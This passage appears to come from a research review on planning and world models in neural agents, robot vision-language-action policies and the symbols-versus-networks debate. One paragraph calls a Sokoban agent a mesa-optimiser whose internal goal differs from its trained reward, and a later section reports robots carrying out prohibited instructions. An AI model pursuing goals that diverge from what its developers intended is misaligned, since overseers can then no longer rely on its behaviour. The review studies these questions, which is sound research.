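The edits were less reliable on ordinary difficult levels. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar agent with 1.29 million parameters. Edits to a box's direction worked 49% of the time, or 82.5% if success required only that at least one of the three alternative directions work without an obvious dead end. Edits to the agent's own direction worked 7% and 21% of the time by the same two measures. The plan seems to consist mainly of box movements, since the agent's own direction matters only when it isn't pushing a box. The box probe predicted at least 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance.

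*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that the plan can be read without a probe. A high activation in one of the network's "right" channels means that a box on that square will go right. Editing these channels redirected boxes 86.3% of the time, slightly more often than editing through the probe did. For the agent's own movements, editing channels worked 53% of the time, compared with 21% for editing through the probe. The researchers think the probes had also picked up channels that were only correlated with the plan.

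After locating the plan, the researchers worked out from the weights how the network builds it. Some filters extend paths forwards from each box, while others extend them backwards from each target. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. If a box has two possible routes, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, including the outer walls, but it solved a 40×40 level when the researchers made the path-extending filters 1.4 times as strong.

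These results also change the group's low-confidence conclusion from 2024 that the agent doesn't generate and compare several plans. The later study found that alternative routes compete within the network, but through activations at individual squares rather than scores for complete plans.

### Why extra time helps

The filters extend a path by only a few squares each time the layers run, so a long plan may be incomplete when the agent must make its first move. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7%. On levels it solved only with this extra time, the agent otherwise pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early. Bush and colleagues also found that the plan their probes read became more accurate while the agent waited.

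The agent sometimes gives itself extra time to plan. Early in a level it may walk in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that the plan grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 at similar points in other levels. Forcing the agent to pause six times eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When the researchers trained versions of the agent that lost less reward by standing still, pauses replaced many of the circles. The circles are therefore unlikely to be just mistakes.

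Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained network that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning. Safety researchers worry that such a goal could differ from the one that training rewarded. The two differ in this agent, but the difference is harmless. The reward penalises every step, and although the path channels don't record a path's length, the agent still tends to choose short routes because their two ends meet sooner.

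### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

A language model that writes a rhyming couplet faces a similar problem, because the second line has to lead naturally to a rhyming word. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from Anthropic, continued "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers injected features for a different word at the line break in a sample of 25 poems, the second line ended with that word 70% of the time. According to *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), the best evidence for planning is that this kind of edit worked only at the line break.

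*What's the plan?* (2026) divides this kind of planning into two parts. The model has to represent the target word in advance, and it has to use that representation to choose the words that lead up to it. The paper reports evidence of planning from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Other studies found rhyme planning mainly in larger models. In *Where's the Plan?* (2026), probes could read the rhyme at the line break only in larger models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters by editing features at the end of the first line. Their evidence about the words leading up to the rhyme is mixed. When they removed the edit but kept the words the model had written under it, the model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, compared with nearly 100% with its original words. The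 words written during the edit therefore suit the original rhyme less well, but often still allow it.

*Planning or Improvisation?* failed to redirect any rhymes in open models. The injected word appeared in 1,545 lines and was the first word in 1,540 of them. But the experiment used features that make a model write a particular word, so it could have missed features that represent a word for later use.

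The Sokoban agent's plan can cover dozens of moves, whereas the evidence from poems concerns one word at the end of a line. But both networks represent a future event at a specific position (a square or a line break), where an edit can change what happens later. Language models fine-tuned to write plans offer a closer parallel. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) reports that linear probes can read from these models whether an action is valid, especially from the middle layers onwards. Training on exploratory random walks gave the most consistent results, much as the taxi models learned a better map from random routes than from the shortest ones.

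### Must a general agent contain a world model?

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned to predict its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and that the agent always observes the full state and has at least two actions. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action, and doesn't change over time.

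A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent. Its choices then determine an estimate P̂ of each probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

Suppose P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1. The error is then at most about 0.105 for goals with 51 steps and 0.033 for goals with 501 steps. Agents that can achieve longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models.

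The proof works by giving the agent a series of either-or goals and observing which option it chooses. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door 70% of the time and that the agent has to pull it ten times. It can aim for the door to open at most k times or more than k times, and its first action shows which option it has chosen. When k is 6, "more than six" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When k is 7, "at most seven" is better, at 62%. An agent that switches from "more than k" to "at most k" as k goes from 6 to 7 must be acting on a probability of around 0.7. The estimate has an error because an imperfect agent may choose wrongly when the options are nearly equal.

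The result doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate goals. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. Richens and colleagues prove that its choices reveal nothing useful about the probabilities. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a model with a low average error.

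The theorem is about an agent's choices, so it doesn't establish where in a network the model is or whether a probe could read it. A table listing the right action for every state and goal would satisfy the theorem without containing anything that looks like a map. Richens and colleagues also stress that the agent need not use the model for planning. Their proof doesn't cover a robot whose camera shows only part of a room, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to such cases. It is also unclear whether current robot policies are general enough. A policy that reaches for an object's old position fails at many simple goals, so the theorem gives little reason to expect an accurate model inside it.

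Developers could conclude from the theorem that they may not need to build a world model, because capable agents acquire one anyway, or that training one directly may be more efficient. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem in support of the second approach and trains a language model to predict how an agent's environment will respond. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) trains a planner on top of a separate world model. The planner needs 9 simulated rollouts per decision, compared with 9,000 for the strongest competing method. When the world model is separate, researchers know which component makes the predictions, but they may still be unable to interpret its activations.

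The term "world model" has several meanings, including models of an environment's dynamics, video generators and learned simulators (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Othello-GPT's board represents the current state of a game, while the theorem is about predicting the next state, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

### Small agents in simple worlds

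Several findings from language models recur in agents that have never processed text. Linear probes can decode the Sokoban agent's intended moves and Othello-GPT's board, and adding a probe's direction to the activations changes the behaviour of both networks. The maze agent stores the position of its cheese redundantly, and π0.5's backbone also seems to spread information across several features.

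Researchers had an unusual advantage with the maze and Sokoban agents because both have convolutional networks and act on grids, which makes it clear in advance which activations correspond to which square. In the images given to a robot policy such as OpenVLA, an object can shift from one patch to another when it or the camera moves. A planned movement through the room has no obvious position in the network.

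The agents are also tiny. OpenVLA has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the maze agent and more than 5,000 times as many as the Sokoban agent. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a second type of network and in a simplified version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Work on more complex agents has begun. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) cites a study of implicit planning in open-ended environments and a 2025 study that tried to reverse-engineer the memory of DreamerV3, an agent that learns an explicit world model.

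## Do the abilities and refusals of language models carry over to robots?

A robot could keep features from its language model and still lose the abilities that went with them, so researchers also have to test what it does. These tests need to distinguish errors in deciding what to do from errors in doing it, because a robot can correctly identify the cup it was asked to fetch and still fail to pick it up.

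### Planning in words

ALFWorld, a simulated household described in text, tests only the first of these. The agent reads what is in the room, types a command such as "open[refrigerator]" and reads what happened, without grasping a door handle. *From Actions to Understanding* (Kaur, Padhi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent based on Llama 2 that failed to place a roll of paper next to the toilet. It went to the toilet and searched the shelves, but then tried to get the paper from a drawer that didn't exist. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and a current model might not make this mistake. The researchers also found that such agents often continue on a failing course.

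A planner for a real robot also has to account for what the robot can do. Guo and colleagues describe two systems that address this. SayCan combines a language model's estimate of which skill is relevant with an estimate of how useful each one is in the current state, and SayPlan checks a proposed plan against a model of the environment. Both depend on skills the robot already has.

In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) had a person do the planning for the model of the same name, which comes from Physical Intelligence and has about 5 billion parameters. The company had collected no robot demonstrations of cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, and the robot failed when simply asked to do this. It did much better when a person gave it one short instruction at a time, such as "open the air fryer". The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model to give these instructions, and the copy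 did roughly as well as the person. π0.7 could therefore already make many of the necessary movements but needed help ordering them.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-PRO*, found a similar problem in a much shorter task. A policy could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when told to do both in a single instruction. A language model could easily split that instruction in two, but the policy might still fail at the second step because there would now be a bowl on the stove.

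### From the right object to the right movement

Jin, Liang and Shen (2026), in *STAGE*, tested whether a robot's movement changes when the meaning of its instruction does. They kept the camera image and the robot's position fixed and changed only the words, for example from "pick up the black bowl" to "pick up the ramekin". They measured the difference between the two predicted movements, a and a′, as

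D = ‖(a − a′)/σ‖

where σ is the typical spread of each of the seven movement values. A movement counted as changed if D was above the 95th percentile of the differences produced by rewording an instruction without changing its meaning.

When the instruction named a different object, OpenVLA's movement changed by more than the threshold in 6.8% of 600 LIBERO examples, and in 5.7% for a version fine-tuned on LIBERO. By definition, rewording the same task exceeds that threshold about 5% of the time, so naming a different object had hardly more effect. Octo-small, another open robot policy, changed its movement in 42.7% of the examples.

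For comparison, Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, identified the requested object every time when the instruction named it and 95.8% of the time when the instruction gave only its position relative to another object. But Qwen2.5-VL isn't part of OpenVLA, so its accuracy can't show that OpenVLA itself represented the correct object. Linear probes provide better evidence because they could decode the target from OpenVLA's activations, though this doesn't show that the policy uses that information.

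A single movement is a narrow test, because two objects in the same direction require the same first movement. However, the result was similar for well-separated objects, and changing the instruction did not reliably redirect the arm in 300 pairs of 20-step rollouts.

The measure also can't distinguish a policy that ignores language from one that overreacts to wording. If rewording alone greatly changes the movement, the threshold rises, and the effect of a real change in meaning may not reach it. OpenVLA may well overreact to wording, since Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *LIBERO-Plus* that rewording the instructions reduced its success rate from 76.5% to 26.8%.

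### Moving the objects, the camera or the arm

The best-known evidence that robot policies are brittle comes from changing the familiar scenes in the LIBERO benchmark. Zhou and colleagues report that policies with success rates above 90% on the standard tasks mostly failed when objects started in different places. In this test on LIBERO-Goal, OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in 38% of rollouts.

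Some of these changes may have been large. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 dropped to zero once an object had moved by more than 0.2 units, and that of π0.5 did so at around 0.4. The paper doesn't define the unit, but this simulator usually uses metres, which would make 0.2 units 20 centimetres, a considerable distance on a table. That would fit the earlier finding that π0.5 can handle shorter displacements but often goes to an object's old position after longer ones.

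Fei and colleagues tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table shows success rates for some of them. The last column gives results for tests in which the researchers moved the target, added other objects, or did both.

| Policy | Standard | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 26.8% | 31.6% |
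| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 61.0% | 70.4% |
| π0-FAST | 85.5% | 66.4% | 24.8% | 63.3% | 70.3% |
| OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 81.5% | 77.1% |
| OFT without wrist camera | 95.3% | 16.8% | 43.7% | 73.2% | 72.3% |

π0's 70.4% in the last column seems to contradict its failure in LIBERO-PRO. Much of the difference probably comes from the added objects, which hardly affected π0, while moving the target reduced its success much more. The wrist camera also makes a large difference. Without it, OFT's success with a moved main camera was 17% instead of 60%.

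The researchers also conclude that the policies tend to ignore language completely. This is hard to reconcile with their own table, in which π0 lost 33 points when instructions were reworded. They report that removing the instruction substantially reduced OFT's success only on the long tasks, but in Grant and colleagues' tests, OFT's success collapsed on LIBERO-Goal without the instruction. When Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) added distracting content to OFT's instructions in *LIBERO-MOR*, OFT kept only 0.4% of its normal success rate. Extra words couldn't have this effect on a policy that ignored them, so OFT seems to use language, though unreliably.

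Newer policies do considerably better on LIBERO-Plus. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that ABot-M0 succeeded in 80.0% of 10,030 altered tasks without extra training, compared with 96.75% on standard LIBERO. It was weakest when the arm started in a different position (60.8%) or the camera had moved (65.7%). The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), which describes movements relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates, succeeded in 82.1% of tasks with a changed layout and 69.7% with a moved camera. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall for its own policy, 2.1 points more than for π0.5. Its policy succeeded in 96.2% of tasks with a new starting position for the arm and 60.9% with a moved camera.

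Scores like these depend heavily on which changes a test includes. π0.5 does well on LIBERO-Plus, but its success rate fell from 97.0% to 62.7% in Chen and colleagues' tests of 22 kinds of disturbance. GR00T N1.7's fell from 95.0% to 57.4%. Under the strongest motion blur, π0.5 kept 0.5% of its normal success rate. Chen and colleagues didn't move the target object, so their tests don't show whether GR00T N1.7 still has the problem that Zhou and colleagues found.

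π0.7's developers tested it on their own robots. Ai and colleagues give success rates that are often above 90% on familiar tasks and between 60% and 80% on unfamiliar tasks or combinations of task and robot. One robot folded shirts in 80% of attempts, although the company had collected no laundry data with it. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with that robot, succeeded 80.6% of the time. A policy limited to replaying recorded movements could hardly do this, particularly as the robot grasped the cloth at a different angle from the one operators had used on the original robot. But the company chose the tasks, and it acknowledges that with so much training data it can't be certain which tasks are really new.

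### More data and larger models

Language models improve fairly predictably with more data and more parameters. For robots, the effect of more data can depend on its quality. Ai and colleagues ranked their laundry demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained versions of π0.7 on the top 30%, 50%, 80% and 100%. When each demonstration carried labels for its speed, quality and mistakes, performance kept improving with more data. Without the labels, adding lower-ranked demonstrations could make the policy worse.

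The variety of the data also mattered. Removing the most diverse 20% of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random 20%. Both experiments show that more data can help, but four dataset sizes on one laundry task are too few to predict how a robot would perform with ten times as much data.

The evidence on size is less encouraging. *VLM4VLA* put nine vision-language models into the same simple policy design and trained each on the same robot data. The table gives results for six of them on three simulated benchmarks. The Calvin score is the average number of tasks completed in a sequence of five.

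| Backbone | Parameters in policy | Calvin | SimplerEnv | LIBERO long tasks |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 2.1 billion | 4.14 | 49.0% | 55.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 4.4 billion | 3.94 | 56.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 8.8 billion | 4.04 | 58.3% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 31.1 billion | 4.08 | 44.8% | 46.8% |
| PaliGemma 1 | 2.9 billion | 3.51 | 55.3% | 44.2% |
| KosMos-2 | 1.7 billion | 3.10 | 60.4% | 55.0% |

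Within the Qwen3-VL family, the smallest model (2B) did best on two of the three benchmarks. The differences on SimplerEnv may be chance, because each score comes from only 96 rollouts and has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 2B model's lead on LIBERO, with 500 rollouts per model, is too large to be chance. The 30B model is also a special case because it uses only part of its network for each token. Larger models might still outperform the 2B model with more robot data.

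### Does a better backbone give a better robot?

A backbone's score on questions about images predicted its performance well on Calvin but not on SimplerEnv or LIBERO. KosMos-2, the smallest model, came last on Calvin and first on SimplerEnv. The paper's text also ranks it first on LIBERO, but its table shows Qwen3-VL 2B slightly ahead. Pretraining clearly mattered, because policies trained from scratch did far worse on Calvin and SimplerEnv.

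The researchers also gave backbones extra training on skills that should help a robot, such as pointing at places in an image or judging distances. One model improved by about 20% at pointing, but none of the resulting policies beat the original on Calvin. *GroundingPI* (2026) concludes instead that training a model to locate things in images helps it learn actions. It builds this skill into the foundation model, which may have more effect than fine-tuning on one dataset.

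*VLM4VLA* identifies vision rather than language as the main bottleneck. Freezing the vision network during robot training cut one policy's success rate on SimplerEnv from 48% to 24%, while freezing the word embeddings barely changed it. But word embeddings are only the table that turns words into vectors. The experiment didn't freeze the language model's layers, so it provides little evidence about how much they matter.

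*VLA Foundry* (2026) seems to be a counterexample, since its policy improved when Qwen3-VL 2B replaced the developers' own backbone. But the new backbone was stronger, larger and from a much more established model family, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference helped. The new policy also beat the group's earlier robot model by more than 20 points, but that model had a different design.

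Papers also disagree about what makes a policy robust. *StarVLA-α* (2026) suggests that a strong backbone explains why its policy does well on LIBERO-Plus after training only on standard LIBERO. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) attributes the robustness gap to how the backbone's output reaches the rest of the policy. Running *VLM4VLA*'s backbone swaps on LIBERO-Plus would help settle this, because they change the backbone while keeping its connection to the rest of the policy the same.

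### Writing before acting

Language models often solve hard problems better when they write out their reasoning first. Some robot models also write out text before they act. According to Guo and colleagues, ECoT writes out a plan and the relevant state of the scene, and RT-H describes the next movement in words before making it.

Intermediate written instructions can control a robot. When coached with short written steps, π0.7 did new tasks, and its behaviour depended on those steps. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, a planner breaks the request into subtasks, so unusual wording in the request never reaches the action expert. Both cases show that a policy can learn to follow intermediate instructions, but neither shows that a policy's own written reasoning explains its movements.

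Pictures sometimes work better than words as an intermediate step. π0.7's training data showed food going from the fridge to the microwave but never the other way. To do the reverse, the robot needed pictures of the desired next state, which a separate image model generated from the instruction.

A more direct test would keep the image and the original instruction fixed and replace the written step, for example "open the drawer" with "pick up the cup". If the movement didn't change, the text would not be driving it. Even reasoning that drives the action can be wrong, as when the Llama 2 agent went looking in a drawer that didn't exist.

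### Can a robot say no?

OpenVLA outputs only movements for a robot arm, so it can't decline a request by writing a refusal, as a language model can. The closest it could come is to keep the arm still.

Jin, Liang and Shen gave OpenVLA blank, impossible and ambiguous instructions. In 92.7% of cases, its predicted movement stayed about as close to the one for the original instruction as it does after harmless rewording. Octo-small did the same for 70.2% of 800 instructions that prohibited an action with phrases such as "do not" or "leave alone". The researchers call this blind execution. The remaining cases aren't necessarily refusals, because any movement that differs enough from the original counts as inhibited.

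Complete rollouts show the same problem. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene and asked for it anyway, the arm closed its gripper on the empty place where the bottle usually stood. When they put a can of alphabet soup there, the arm picked up the soup. π0.5 likewise carried out nearly every task that Grant and colleagues told it not to do.

Following instructions better doesn't solve this. Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to put the dishes in the trash and the trash in the bin for dishes, the reverse of what it had seen in training. It followed the instruction much more reliably than earlier models did. This showed, as they intended, that language could override habits learned in training, but a household robot should probably have asked whether its owner meant to throw away the dishes.

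Hsieh and colleagues (2025) worked on teaching vision-language-action models to reject impossible requests. Another approach leaves the policy unchanged and has a separate model check each instruction. KnowNo, one of the systems that Guo and colleagues review, asks for clarification when the instruction and the scene leave it too uncertain about what to do.

Jin, Liang and Shen used Qwen2.5-VL to fill in a form for each instruction, with entries for the target, whether it exists, and which actions are forbidden. Software then decided whether the robot could move. This blocked all 800 prohibited instructions, whereas simply asking Qwen2.5-VL for a yes-or-no decision blocked 36.5%. On 300 more varied invalid instructions, the simple question did better:

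| Check | Invalid instructions blocked | Normal instructions allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yes-or-no question | 87.0% | 98.2% |
| Form | 78.0% | 94.0% |
| Both combined | 100% | 92.2% |

False refusals matter more when invalid instructions are rare. If 10 in 1,000 instructions are invalid, the combined check would stop all ten and about 77 normal ones, while the yes-or-no question would miss one or two invalid instructions and stop about 18 normal ones. A user who has to repeat one request in thirteen might well turn the check off.

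These results suggest that a language model's ability to judge requests can still be useful in a robot if the model remains available to judge them. Retraining the model to output movements doesn't seem to preserve its ability to refuse, at least in OpenVLA. π0.5 and π0.7 can work from subtasks written in words, so the planner could write a refusal, but only if it was trained to.

None of the instructions in these tests was dangerous. Declining harmful requests is harder for a robot than for a chatbot because the danger may depend on the robot's surroundings rather than the wording of the request. "Put the bowl in the oven" is a reasonable request if the bowl is glass. In Buurmeijer and colleagues' experiment, the unmodified π0.5 chose the glass bowl only about half the time, and a check of the instruction alone would not have caught the wrong choices.

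## Does systematic thought require symbols?

A person who can put the soup in the basket and the butter on the stove can also put the soup on the stove. Philosophers and psychologists call this systematicity, meaning that anyone who has one such ability also has the others that rearrange the same parts. Robot policies that keep reaching for an object's old place seem to lack it. Cognitive scientists have debated since long before these robots existed whether a mind needs symbols to be systematic or whether a network of simple units is enough.

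### Symbols and networks

The classic statement of the symbolic view is Newell and Simon's *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), which defines a physical symbol system. Such a system has symbols, which are physical patterns that combine into larger expressions, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression designates an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. Newell and Simon hypothesise that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Necessary" means that any generally intelligent system will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system, and "sufficient" means that people could organise any large enough symbol system to be intelligent. They present the hypothesis as an empirical claim. An intelligent network that contained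 no symbols would refute the claim of necessity.

Connectionists such as David Rumelhart and James McClelland explained thinking with networks of simple units. Each unit adds up the activity it receives through weighted connections, and learning changes the weights. A network stores its knowledge in these weights and represents things at a given moment as patterns of activity. In 1988, Paul Smolensky argued that a network typically has many "sub-symbols" where a symbolic theory has one symbol. Today's language models and robot policies descend from these networks.

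Both sides accept that minds have internal states that represent things, but they disagree about whether these states have parts. In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn compare a symbolic machine with a connectionist network, both of which infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine has a rule that turns any expression of the form "P and Q" into P. Its expression for "A and B" physically contains the one for A, so the same rule also works for "C and D". The network has one node for "A and B", another for A, and a connection between them, which doesn't let it infer C from "C and D". They argue that spreading each node over thousands of units wouldn't change this, because the pieces of a pattern needn't represent anything on their own.

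### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against connectionism has four steps:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. Structure explains this. If both thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and thinking depends on the arrangement, then a mind that can form one can form the other.
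3. A network whose representations have no such parts gives no reason to expect systematicity. It could just as easily have one thought and lack the other.
4. A network whose representations do have such parts, and whose processing depends on them, is a symbol system made out of units. It may show how a brain implements symbols, but it is not an alternative to them.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first step by comparing a speaker with someone who has memorised a phrase book. That person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Nobody knows their own language in this way. Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim to animals. They are prepared to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle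 is larger.

The second step also assumes compositionality, which means that a part makes roughly the same contribution to meaning wherever it appears. "Bucket" is an exception in "kicked the bucket", because knowing the word doesn't help anyone understand the idiom.

They also criticise networks in which a single feature stands for both a thing and its role, such as "John as the one who loves". A network could have that feature but lack "John as the one who is loved", since the two have nothing in common. A robot policy would have the same weakness if it had features for "soup on the left" and "butter on the right" instead of separate features for soup, butter, left and right.

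In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied that many connectionists already used structured representations, so structure can't be the main point of disagreement. The dispute then depends mainly on the fourth step and on whether every structured network merely implements symbols.

### A cup and a plate in four numbers

Smolensky's answer, which he published in full in 1990, is a way to combine vectors that keeps track of which thing has which role. Let cup = (2, 1) and plate = (1, 2). If a network simply adds them, it gets (3, 3) whether the cup is on the plate or the plate is on the cup. Smolensky gives each role a vector as well, say top = (1, 1) and under = (1, −1), and takes the tensor product of thing and role, which is the table of all products of their entries. With a semicolon marking the start of a new row, cup ⊗ top is [2 2; 1 1].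 The two scenes are then

cup on plate = cup ⊗ top + plate ⊗ under = [2 2; 1 1] + [1 −1; 2 −2] = [3 1; 3 −1]

plate on cup = plate ⊗ top + cup ⊗ under = [1 1; 2 2] + [2 −2; 1 −1] = [3 −1; 3 1]

The network finds what is on top by multiplying the table by the vector for "top" and dividing by 2, the squared length of that vector. The first table gives (3 + 1, 3 − 1)/2 = (2, 1), the vector for the cup. The second gives (3 − 1, 3 + 1)/2 = (1, 2), the vector for the plate. The answers are exact because the two role vectors are at right angles. Anything that has a vector can fill either role, so a network that can represent one scene can represent the other.

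Defenders of symbols have two replies. The first is the fourth step of the original argument, that a network that computes with things and roles is implementing a symbol system. The second came in 1990 from Fodor and Brian McLaughlin, who objected that none of the four numbers in [3 1; 3 −1] is the cup, so the cup is not really present as a part and cannot cause anything. They added that the theory has to explain why minds must be systematic, not just show that a network can be. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's proposal among several attempts to meet the challenge and judges it generally unclear whether any of them succeeds.

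The replies conflict, since the first treats the cup as a real part of the table and the second denies this. An experiment could help to choose between them. If replacing the contribution of cup ⊗ top with that of spoon ⊗ top made the network behave as though a spoon were on the plate, it would be hard to maintain that the part has no causal role.

### Learning to recombine

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, could follow new combinations of familiar commands. They trained the networks to translate instructions such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the networks translated over 99% of the rest correctly. But when the training data included "jump" only on its own, and other verbs in every combination, the networks correctly translated only about 1% of commands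 such as "jump twice". Testing a network on a random sample of commands can therefore make it look far more systematic than it is.

Lake and Baroni's 2023 network did much better. They trained a small transformer on a long series of invented languages that used the same words with different meanings. The network therefore couldn't rely on memorised meanings and had to work out each word's meaning from a few examples, then recombine the words. On new instructions it was about as accurate as human volunteers, at around 80%, and it made some of the same mistakes. It also solved nearly all of the "jump" commands. It still failed when the correct answer was longer than those in training, although a system that applies a rule for repetition should be able to handle longer answers.

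The 2023 result shows that a network can learn to be systematic without its designers building in symbols. It doesn't refute Fodor and Pylyshyn, who can say that the training taught the network to implement symbols. They can also point to the 2018 result as evidence that nothing in the design of a network guarantees systematicity. Accuracy alone can't show whether the network implements symbols, because a symbol system and a network without symbols could give the same answers.

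Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum published a broader defence of symbols in 2023. They define a language of thought by six properties, including discrete parts, roles that stay the same whatever fills them, and logical operators such as "not" and "or". They argue that many of these properties occur together in adult perception, infants, animals and automatic reasoning, and that a language of thought is the best explanation. In replies printed in the same journal, some commentators questioned whether language-like properties are evidence of a language-like architecture. Lake and Baroni's network gives this objection some support, because it behaves much as if its words were symbols filling roles.

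### Tags in language models

Fodor and Pylyshyn claim that in a symbolic mind, the parts of an expression correspond to real physical structures that cause behaviour, so symbols are more than a useful description of such a mind. Interpretability researchers can test a claim of this kind in a network by checking whether the network stores the parts separately and whether swapping them changes its behaviour.

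Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, ran such a test on language models. The model reads that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in the capital city of Thailand, and then has to name the city where Bob lives. Feng and Steinhardt proposed that it adds matching tags to the two members of each pair. For the k-th pair,

activation at the name = f(name) + b(k)

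activation at the country = g(country) + c(k)

The tags b(k) and c(k) depend only on which pair a name or country belongs to. The researchers estimated how the first pair's tags differ from the second's by averaging over 500 samples, so that the particular names and countries cancelled out. They then swapped the tags of the two countries, the two names, or both. The table shows how often the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model still answered according to the original text.

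| Change to the activations | First person | Second person |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries exchange tags | 0% | 3% |
| Names exchange tags | 0% | 1% |
| Both exchange tags | 97% | 99% |
| Random vectors of the same size | 97–98% | 100% |

The fourth row is the most convincing. Making either exchange alone reverses the answers, and making both restores them. This would be very unlikely if the edits were only damaging the model.

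The tags also transfer between tasks. In texts with three person-country pairs, the model was right 88% of the time with tags from the same task, 71% with tags from a task about coloured shapes, and 31% with random tags, which is about chance. So the tags work much like variables in a symbolic theory, whose role doesn't depend on what fills them. Fodor and McLaughlin's objection is also weaker here, because the name and the country each have their own activation.

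In other ways, the tags are unlike classical symbols. Mixtures of tags also work as tags, and when two tags are too similar, the model confuses them and its accuracy falls to about 50%. Smaller models showed the mechanism less clearly, and Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task that relied on a different mechanism. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covers nine models and ten tasks, reports that retrieval by a pair's position is reliable near the beginning and end of a text but not in the middle, where the models also rely on the content of the words and on a more direct pointer to the answer. All these tests use simple pairs, whereas expressions in a language of thought can nest inside one another.

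The model adds its tags instead of multiplying them as Smolensky does, so the binding depends on each word having its own position. Summing over positions gives cup + plate + tag 1 + tag 2, no matter which tag belongs to the cup. Averaging over positions, as Swann and colleagues did when they trained SAEs on robot policies, would erase this kind of binding before the analysis began.

Vision-language models also have to keep track of which object is where. *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models* (2026) extracts a "spatial ID" from the activation at an object's name. The method places the same object in every cell of a grid, averages over images, and removes what that object's activations have in common. Averaging the remainders over different objects gives one vector per location. The vectors for places on the left are closer to the activation for the word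 "left". *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026) extracts similar vectors from another model, LLaVA-1.6, and tests whether they predict locations in held-out examples. Some vision-language models therefore seem to store an object's location separately from its identity, at least in part.

*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) measures binding with conditional binding information, I(O; Z | F), which is the information that a representation Z carries about the objects O beyond what the features F already explain. Suppose that a scene contains either a red cup and a blue plate or a blue cup and a red plate, with equal probability. Both scenes contain red, blue, a cup and a plate, so the features alone leave one bit of uncertainty about which scene it is. A representation that supplies that bit has bound the colours to the objects. Separate probes could detect all four features even if the representation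 supplied none of that information.

### Soup, or the place where the soup was

Grant and colleagues state that an object and its location during training vary together in every feature a robot policy learns. If so, the policy has the combined features that Fodor and Pylyshyn criticised. But they make this remark in their introduction and did not measure it feature by feature. It would be hard to measure on LIBERO, because if the soup always stands in the same place, a feature for soup and a feature for that place are active at the same times.

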